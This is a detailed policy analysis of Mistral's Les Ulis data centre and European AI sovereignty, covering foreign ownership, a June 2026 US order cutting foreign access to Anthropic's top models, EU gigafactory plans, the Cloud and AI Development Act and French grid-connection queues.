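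Mistral's non-European ownership may be close to the limit. In May, Mensch put the share held by American venture funds at under 30%. If the September round consisted entirely of new shares, it would have reduced that to under 26% and given the buyers at most 14.3%. The non-European total could then have reached 40%, just over the limit, if all the buyers had been non-European. Some were European, which lowers the figure, but Nvidia and other foreign companies that already held shares may raise it. Mistral does not publish enough to show whether it exceeds the limit.

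Mistral can avoid the problem for sensitive work through its partner Numspot, which is seeking the certificate for a service that runs Mistral's models. Even a certified service would still be vulnerable if updates stopped. Strubel also pointed out that the certificate does not protect customers from the cloud operator.

The rules may soon be set at the European level. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission proposed a law on cloud and AI development that includes a sovereignty standard for clouds, and Chatelain wants it to be as strict as SecNumCloud. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's public affairs director, told the deputies that a loosely established local company should not qualify. She said that no foreign entity should control the provider and that American courts should never have authority over the stored data. Mistral would have to show that its own business in the United States does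 not give American courts that authority.

### The American order of June 2026

The danger of depending on a foreign AI service became more concrete two weeks after the Les Ulis announcement. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. The order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to be sure of complying, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported.

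The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* explains that a restriction on foreigners became a worldwide outage because people of all nationalities shared the same cloud service, and the only practical way to exclude some of them was to exclude everyone. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls and advised companies to consider checking their users' nationality.

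Anthropic understood that the government had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. The company called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Its other models remained available, but Amazon's cloud business said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access to the two models for "all users in all regions", according to LBC (2026). Customers who used Fable through an Amazon data centre in Europe therefore lost access too.

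The order also interrupted plans to widen access to Mythos. Anthropic was about to share it with 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries so that they could look for weaknesses in their software. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the cybersecurity and technology industries, though not specifically in Europe. Europe's access was already limited, and Strubel told the inquiry in April that ANSSI could not use Mythos.

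Chatelain interpreted the order as a sign of hostility towards Europe and used it to argue for a rule favouring European suppliers in public purchasing. Martin (2026), in *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*, described it as part of a growing conflict between Anthropic and the Trump administration. Martin's explanation fits the facts better, since American customers lost the models too. But European buyers have reason to worry whatever the motive, because they lost a service they were using over a dispute they had no part in. A contract might not protect them. Amazon promises twelve months' notice before ending services in its European sovereign cloud, but Chatelain warned that a presidential order could override such a clause.

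A customer using a Mistral model at Les Ulis would not have lost access to it that day, because Mistral has its own copy of the weights and no American developer can withdraw them. Mistral also has its own copy of the Chinese model it hosts. Z.ai, which developed that model, could stop publishing new versions but could not withdraw Mistral's copy.

Mistral's models would replace Anthropic's only for tasks they can do well enough. Mensch testified that Mistral's models could find all the vulnerabilities publicly credited to Mythos, but a flaw is easier to find once someone else has shown that it exists. In July the Assemblée nationale inquiry still concluded that Europeans did not have frontier models.

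It is hard to tell how much the order changed what European companies buy. Several large companies reserved future capacity from Mistral two months later, but none of the four buyers quoted in Mistral's announcement mentioned the order. Olivier Sichel of Caisse des Dépôts came closest when he called innovating without foreign suppliers "an imperative for Europe".

### Who could gain control of Mistral?

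Mistral operates the machines, so a change in its ownership could matter more than anything the landlord does. Mensch told the deputies that the company turns down offers to buy it and eventually wants to list on a stock exchange. This is only an intention, and investors may disagree with it if growth slows or someone makes a very high bid.

The French government can already block some foreign takeovers. Chatelain considers this insufficient because it does not cover other decisions about how a company uses strategic assets, and proposes a "golden share" in Mistral. This special share would let the state veto sales of those assets and approve large changes in ownership, however small its own stake. Parliament would first have to amend a rule that limits golden shares to companies that existed in 2018. Bpifrance would also need to raise its stake in Mistral from 2% to 5%.

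A golden share would protect France more than it would protect Mistral's other customers. Mensch said that about 75% of revenue comes from Europe but only about 30% from France. French export controls also apply to Mistral's technology because it has military uses. A German or Singaporean customer that moves from an American supplier to Mistral still depends on a foreign government, although it may trust Paris more than Washington or prefer not to depend on only one of them.

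Customers have less direct power. European revenue reduces the harm American buyers could do by leaving, but Mensch gave his figures before the multibillion-dollar Microsoft agreement, which may make Mistral more dependent on a single American customer. Microsoft could not use that agreement to switch off Les Ulis, but it could still put pressure on Mistral, which pays the rent.

### The case that Les Ulis increases control

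Mensch's testimony suggests a sensible defence of the site. In his opening statement he said Europe obviously could not compete in AI without depending on companies from elsewhere. He wanted Europeans to stop treating sovereignty as isolation and to ask what leverage they have. Europe has little to bargain with if it imports all its digital services, but it can answer threats with its own if it makes and exports some of them. On this view, buying Nvidia's chips is compatible with greater independence if Mistral uses them to build a service that others need.

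The main gain from Les Ulis is time. The June order took effect almost at once, whereas a ban on chip sales would weaken Les Ulis over several years. Mistral could use those years to buy chips elsewhere, make its models more efficient or wait for American policy to change. Sanctions on the landlord would work much faster, but the American government would have to be targeting Mistral itself, whereas in June European customers lost a service because of a dispute between that government and an American company.

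The site also keeps more money in Europe than a hyperscaler's data centre would. According to the Assemblée nationale report, France keeps none of the value when a hyperscaler serves it from abroad, and gains mainly construction work and electricity sales when the hyperscaler builds in France. Most of the value stays in the EU only when a European company sells the service, runs its own or open models, and raises at least some of its funds in Europe. Mistral meets these conditions at Les Ulis. Mensch put the gross margin on such services at around 50% and said it pays for research, including training new models.

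### The case that it changes little

The critics' best argument is that Mistral depends on American companies. Most of what it spends on computers at Les Ulis probably goes to Nvidia, and its rent goes to a subsidiary of a Texas-based group. Mistral also has to buy new chips every few years to keep earning its margin. The US government could put pressure on Mistral through either Nvidia or the landlord.

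Some of this dependence was avoidable. Mistral could not have bought comparable chips from a European company, but it could have looked for a European landlord, as it did at Bruyères-le-Châtel and Borlänge. It depends less on American companies at Les Ulis than when it rents GPUs from Microsoft, but more than at those two sites. Mistral has not explained why it chose Les Ulis, though it was probably because the space was already finished. Mensch admitted that the company relies on partners because it does not handle buildings, transformers or cooling.

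Chatelain calls for a moratorium on data centres developed by non-European companies, and separately on those not intended for European users. Les Ulis has a European user but an American-owned developer, so the moratorium would block a new campus of the same kind. Her proposed licensing system would also require immunity from non-European law, which the landlord could not offer. But Chatelain observes that a developer's nationality does not determine who uses the computing power. That is a reason to treat Les Ulis more leniently, and a rule based on the tenant would have reflected it better.

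Both cases are sound, but they rest on different comparisons. A company that now sends its data to an American AI service would gain real protection by moving to Mistral at Les Ulis, especially against a sudden shutdown. A hospital or ministry that already runs open models on its own machines would lose some control, because it would also depend on Mistral, its subcontractors and an American-owned landlord.

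## How much does it add to Europe's AI computing capacity?

Les Ulis adds very little to the European total. Its 10 megawatts equal about 1% of the capacity of all French data centres at the end of 2025, and about 1% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in operation, which is American. It looks bigger by number of AI chips, with perhaps a sixth as many as the EU's most powerful public AI centre. The EU and France are planning more than a hundred times as much capacity, but in early December 2026 most of that had not been built and some of the funding was unconfirmed.

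### Ten megawatts in proportion

Most published figures give the power of all types of data centre, and only a few cover AI sites alone or count AI chips. The table assumes that Les Ulis has 4,100 GPUs, the best estimate based on Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

| Compared with | Size | What the figure covers | Les Ulis as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Realty's contracts in France | about 250 MW | All computing | 4% |
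| All French data centres, end of 2025 | 900 MW | All computing | 1.1% |
| Power reserved for French data-centre projects | 25,000 MW | All computing, not built | 0.04% |
| Colossus 2, United States | 946 MW | AI only | 1.1% |
| Nebius's site at Béthune, northern France | 240 MW | AI only, not built | 4% |
| The EU's most powerful AI factory | about 25,000 chips | AI chips | 16% |
| Seven EU gigafactories at full size | up to 600,000 chips | AI chips, not built | 0.7% |

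The two national figures come from a post by President Macron on 1 December 2026, reproduced in enikos.gr's *Μακρόν και Γέτεν κινητοποιούν οκτώ βιομηχανικούς κολοσσούς*. Macron did not say whether the 900 megawatts include cooling. Either way, Colossus 2, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, has about as much power as all the data centres in France had a year ago. The research group Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2's IT power in September 2026, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

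Europe appears to have no reliable public total for AI chips, because companies seldom disclose how many they have. The best substitute comes from the EU's plans for "gigafactories", very large AI data centres with public backing. The smaller ones must start with at least as many advanced chips as Europe's most powerful AI factory and later triple that number, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*. Sofokleous10's *Η Ελλάδα στις χώρες που διεκδικούν τα AI gigafactories της ΕΕ* (2026) gives their size as 25,000 to 75,000 chips, so the most powerful AI factory has about 25,000. If that is the German supercomputer JUPITER, as seems likely, its chips are a generation older than the ones Mistral has been buying, and comparing chip counts understates Les Ulis's computing capacity.

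Mensch told the Assemblée nationale in May that within five years AI would need about one kilowatt per person, or half a GPU, at a cost of roughly €10,000 a year. He was thinking of employees who delegate work to agents all day. At that rate, the site's 10 megawatts would be enough for 10,000 people. If people used it only to chat, the site could serve a few hundred thousand to two million of them.

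Mensch forecast that Europe would need 400 gigawatts, which would take 40,000 sites like Les Ulis. That is probably too high, because it assumes 400 million users when the EU has only about 200 million people in work, and because he was forecasting demand for a product he sells. But even a hundredth of his total, 4 gigawatts, would be more than four times the current capacity of all French data centres.

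#### Does it add anything new?

Les Ulis adds AI computers to Europe but probably no data-centre space, because Digital Realty was developing the campus and had its grid connection before Mistral arrived. If Mistral had not taken the 10 megawatts, another tenant probably would have, and it might well have been American. *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the campaign group Open Future, cites a European Commission finding that landlords often lease new colocation space to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, whose contracts pay back the investment faster.

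The site may therefore add almost nothing to Europe's total computing capacity in the long run, but it adds nearly its full 10 megawatts to the capacity that European companies operate. That increase, though still small, is the relevant one for a policy meant to reduce dependence on American clouds.

### What Europe and France are doing

| Measure | What it promises | State in early December 2026 |
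|---|---|---|
| EU AI factories | 19 centres and 13 smaller branches | Some running, others being set up |
| EU AI gigafactories | Up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion of public and at least €20 billion of private money | Bidding under way, operation likely around the end of 2028 |
| Cloud and AI Development Act | Three times today's data-centre capacity in five to seven years | Draft law |
| Preference for European suppliers | More public orders for European companies | Partly French policy, still a proposal at EU level |
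| French sites and permits | Prepared land and faster approval | In use, but most of the reserved power is not built |
| European Future AI Initiative | 100 million GPU-hours a year for research | Seven countries studying it |

#### AI factories and gigafactories

The AI factories are the only EU measure in the table that already provides computing. They are public centres built around supercomputers, where researchers and companies can develop AI. EuroHPC, the EU's supercomputing partnership, had 12 supercomputers in July 2026 and was still setting up the 19 factories, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-Gigafabriken* (2026). The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* calls all 19 "existing", which seems premature.

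The European Commission announced the AI gigafactories in February 2025 and opened the tender on 30 July 2026. It plans up to four medium sites and up to three large ones. The large sites would have 40,000 to 100,000 chips each, and 100,000 chips would need about 240 megawatts if they used as much power per GPU as Mistral's site at Bruyères. Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato* gives a gigafactory's power as more than 120 megawatts, which would fit an early stage of a large site.

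If all seven sites go ahead, the EU will contribute €1 billion in the first phase and €4 billion in the second, and member states must at least match it. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that only about €1 billion was committed. The €4 billion depends on the EU budget after 2027, which governments are still negotiating.

Even the committed money is a promise by the EU and member states to buy computing time once a site is running, so the companies must raise all the money to build it themselves, at least €4–5 billion by the Commission's estimate. The EU's purchases can equal up to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment, with the states adding at least as much. As with Mistral's European Compute Units, the customer's promise to buy helps the builder to borrow.

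In October the Commission moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence of failure, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment. But Deutsche Telekom, which was considering a bid, was wary of the economics, according to TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance*.

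The 3 December deadline applied only to the large sites, and bids for medium ones are due by 4 February 2027. The French companies Orange and Iliad belong to a consortium called AION, but France was not among the five countries that Sofokleous10 listed as backing bids for a large site. A French gigafactory would therefore probably be a medium one. The Commission expects to choose the winners in the first half of 2027, and each site must start operating within 18 months of signing its contract.

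#### A law to triple capacity

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. The act is meant to address a shortage of computing capacity and dependence on foreign providers, according to European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). It would simplify permits and investment. On 11 November, the two members leading the Parliament's work presented a draft report that also calls for "acceleration zones" where data centres could get approval faster, according to the law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). The Parliament still has to settle its position and agree on a text with the national governments.

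The target of tripling capacity covers all data centres, not just those for AI. Tripling in five to seven years requires growth of 17 to 25% a year. Coquio of Digital Realty told the Assemblée nationale that the market was growing by 10 to 15% a year, a pace at which tripling would take eight to twelve years. To triple its own 900 megawatts, France would need another 1,800, or 180 sites the size of Les Ulis.

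Additional capacity would not necessarily be European-owned. The draft does not limit who may build data centres, according to *Cloud*, an article on the German site digital-magazin.de. The European Pirate Party fears that faster permits could strengthen the large American companies, which have the most money to build.

#### Public orders for European suppliers

Supporters of a European preference want governments to provide the demand that European cloud companies lack. At a hearing on 20 May (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 46*, 2026), David Amiel, France's minister for public accounts, told deputies that American companies receive 80% of what European businesses and administrations spend on cloud services and software. Anne Le Hénanff, the minister for AI, said France was working with Germany on criteria for what counts as a European supplier, such as the location of its headquarters,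 data and staff.

On 2 December, France and the Netherlands asked the EU for a "targeted preference" in strategic technologies, based on how much value a supplier creates in the EU (IO+'s *France and the Netherlands want EU to build its own AI hardware* (2026)). The request does not bind buyers.

Reinier van Lanschot, who co-leads the Parliament's work on the draft act, said European companies were asking for customers rather than subsidies, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*. Mensch made a similar case to the deputies. A company that knows who will buy its tokens can borrow and build sooner. Public bodies are among the biggest buyers in Europe and accounted for about 20% of Mistral's software revenue, so Mistral would benefit directly.

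Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, argued the opposing view for CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google. The strongest objection is that preferring European suppliers narrows the choice, so public bodies could pay more or get a worse service. Separate national definitions of "European" would also make it harder for a French company to sell in Germany, which is a good reason for common EU criteria.

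The draft act is milder than this dispute suggests, since American companies could still compete for most government work. It sorts cloud services into four levels of sovereignty. The Commission expects 70% of government data to need only the lowest level, which requires keeping the data in European data centres, and another 20% to need protection against a foreign shutdown. Only the top two levels, for about 10% of the data, require a provider based and controlled in the EU.

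#### French sites and recent pledges

At the Paris AI summit of February 2025, the French government presented 35 sites it considered ready for data centres. Preparing a site means choosing land near strong power lines and starting the studies and procedures before a developer arrives. The government also hopes to halve planning approval times. Macron's 25 gigawatts show that developers are interested, but France had built less than 4% of that by the end of 2025.

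In one of the more definite projects, the Amsterdam-based cloud company Nebius plans to spend €8 billion turning a former Bridgestone tyre factory at Béthune into a 240-megawatt AI data centre. Digital Realty plans another 520 megawatts in France, including 200 at Dugny, north of Paris, and has promised to make the investment by 2030.

Mistral and the chip-equipment maker ASML also pledged to develop European computing capacity at a summit in Paris on 2–3 December, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. The summit's projects did not yet have settled funding or detailed plans, according to TechCentral.ie's *European AI initiative aims to narrow the technology gap*.

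At the same summit, seven countries including France launched the European Future AI Initiative, a non-profit research laboratory. Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the countries are considering giving it 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. That equals about 11,400 GPUs running continuously. With 4,100 GPUs, Les Ulis could provide 36 million GPU-hours a year, more than a third as much. Les Ulis is therefore quite large by the standards of European public research, though small for a commercial site. The countries would reserve time on existing public machines rather than add new ones.

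### Plenty of electricity, few connections

France produces more electricity than it uses. Mensch put the average surplus at nearly 9 gigawatts, several hundred times what Les Ulis could draw, including cooling. Coquio expected the surplus to last at least two or three decades and noted that French consumption has been falling since 2005.

The difficulty is getting electricity to a particular site. A large data centre needs a substation and high-voltage lines with spare capacity, and these take years to plan and build. Coquio said he saw the same bottleneck from Greece to Portugal. Key4biz names the grid as one of the main challenges for Italy's gigafactory bid.

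French grid companies have handled requests in the order they arrive. A developer can therefore reserve power for a project with no customers or finance, while a company that is ready to build must wait or look elsewhere. Coquio called these reservations "phantom projects". He said the energy regulator (CRE) and the grid companies seemed to be moving from "first applicant, first served" to serving mature projects first, but that the change was not final in May 2026. It is unclear whether it has taken effect since.

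Judging by Macron's 25 gigawatts, France seems to need a change like this. If developers built everything they have reserved and ran it at full load, it would use almost three times the average surplus. Actual consumption would be lower, because operators reserve more than they use, and many of the projects will probably never be built. Removing those projects from the queue would let other companies connect without new power lines.

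The authorities could test a project's maturity by asking for evidence of land, permits, finance or signed customers, but the richest companies can usually show all of these soonest. Mensch feared that American companies would take most of the surplus within two years, because they can afford to build before they have customers. At his estimate of $50 billion per gigawatt, using all 9 gigawatts would cost about $450 billion. A rule based only on maturity would remove phantom projects but might help American companies take the surplus sooner.

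Mensch wanted faster permits and some way of reserving energy. He said that European law currently requires neutral access to electricity, so France could not simply keep its surplus for European companies. Chatelain, the inquiry's rapporteur, objected that the electricity supply is limited too, which raises the question of what uses should come first. Coquio accepted that the state might have to set criteria, since factories, transport and data centres all need connections.

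Mistral avoided the queue at Les Ulis because Digital Realty already had a connection there. Digital Realty has connections for 400 to 450 megawatts across its French data centres, including power for cooling. Its contracts for 250 megawatts of IT power would need about 310 megawatts in total at the efficiency its French business has claimed. The remaining 90 to 140 megawatts could supply only about seven to eleven more tenants the size of Mistral, if the halls were ready and existing customers did not need the power.

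### Which capacity should Europe build?

#### Many modest sites

Mensch told the deputies that Europe should plan for a network of sites rather than giga-factories, and could well build several of 100 megawatts. He said Mistral often sets up clusters of about 40 megawatts and was planning an 80-megawatt centre in France for 2027. The main advantage of smaller sites is speed, because they can use existing connections, whereas Mensch did not expect Mistral to reach a gigawatt at one site until 2028 or 2029.

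Smaller sites are also more resilient. Coquio said his customers never put all their AI or cloud capacity in one building or with one provider. A developer that builds in stages can stop if demand is lower than expected, and each stage gets newer chips.

The largest training runs need huge numbers of GPUs close together, so a European company could not match the biggest American runs by combining scattered 10-megawatt halls. A modest cluster can still achieve a lot, as Mistral's trillion-weight model shows.

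#### A few very large ones

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, called access to the "raw scale of computing power" in gigafactories a strategic necessity. Mensch's evidence partly supports this. He said Mistral makes its cheaper models by distilling them from larger ones, and has to train the large models itself to know what they contain and control them. If Europe had only inference sites, it would need someone else to supply the models.

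Large sites may also use land and equipment more efficiently. Mensch said a transformer station is about the same size for 100 megawatts as for a gigawatt. This seems to contradict Coquio, who saw no economies of scale and gave the same cost per megawatt for every operator. Both could be right, since Coquio meant data centre costs in general and Mensch was partly describing the benefit of keeping training GPUs together.

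Demand is the main weakness of the gigafactory plan. Open Future says the tender lets hyperscalers act as anchor customers, and that their services at the site may be exempt from its sovereignty conditions. A project meant to reduce dependence on American cloud companies could therefore end up renting space to them. A senior Commission official said demand had already saturated Europe's existing infrastructure, according to Sofokleous10. However, the AI factories' branches help start-ups free of charge, so heavy use of public machines does not show how much companies would pay to use a gigafactory.

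A gigafactory doesn't have to be in one place. The Swedish telecoms company Telia and its partners propose to spread theirs across Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. That would make it easier to find power and reduce the damage from a failure, but it would lose some of the advantage a single site has for training.

#### Applications first

Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's envoy for industrial AI, wants Europe to put less effort into its own frontier models and more into using AI in industry. On 16 September, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen similarly said that Europe could gain the most value from frontier technology without developing it, and that its high-quality industrial data was an advantage.

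The economic argument for this is strong. A factory that uses AI to reduce waste benefits no matter who trained the model. Chips lose value quickly, and a customer that rents computing leaves the risk of idle machines to the provider. Neither Snabe nor von der Leyen said that Europe should rely on American clouds, and von der Leyen wanted European computing capacity for national security. But three American companies hold about 70% of the EU cloud market, so in practice they would supply much of the computing for these applications.

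Mensch objected that the money would then pay for research elsewhere. He expected European companies to spend 10% of their payroll on AI within three to four years, as Mistral does, which would add about €1 trillion a year to the trade deficit if they imported all of it. That is an extreme case, because few companies use AI as heavily as an AI developer. His point about research is sound even if the sum is much smaller. The American order that cut off Anthropic's best models in June is another reason for companies not to depend on a single foreign supplier.

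#### Where Les Ulis fits

Les Ulis fits the strategy of building many modest sites. It also suits a policy that puts applications first, because industrial applications need inference and Mistral can supply it without an American cloud. It adds little training capacity, apart from freeing GPUs at Bruyères that would otherwise handle customers' requests.

Modest sites are the best option for inference over the next two years, since no gigafactory is likely to be running before 2028. But Europe can expand this way only as far as the supply of finished halls with spare power allows. Once those halls are taken, even a company that wants only 10 or 20 megawatts will need someone to get a new grid connection, and the rules for the connection queue may matter more than any of the subsidies.
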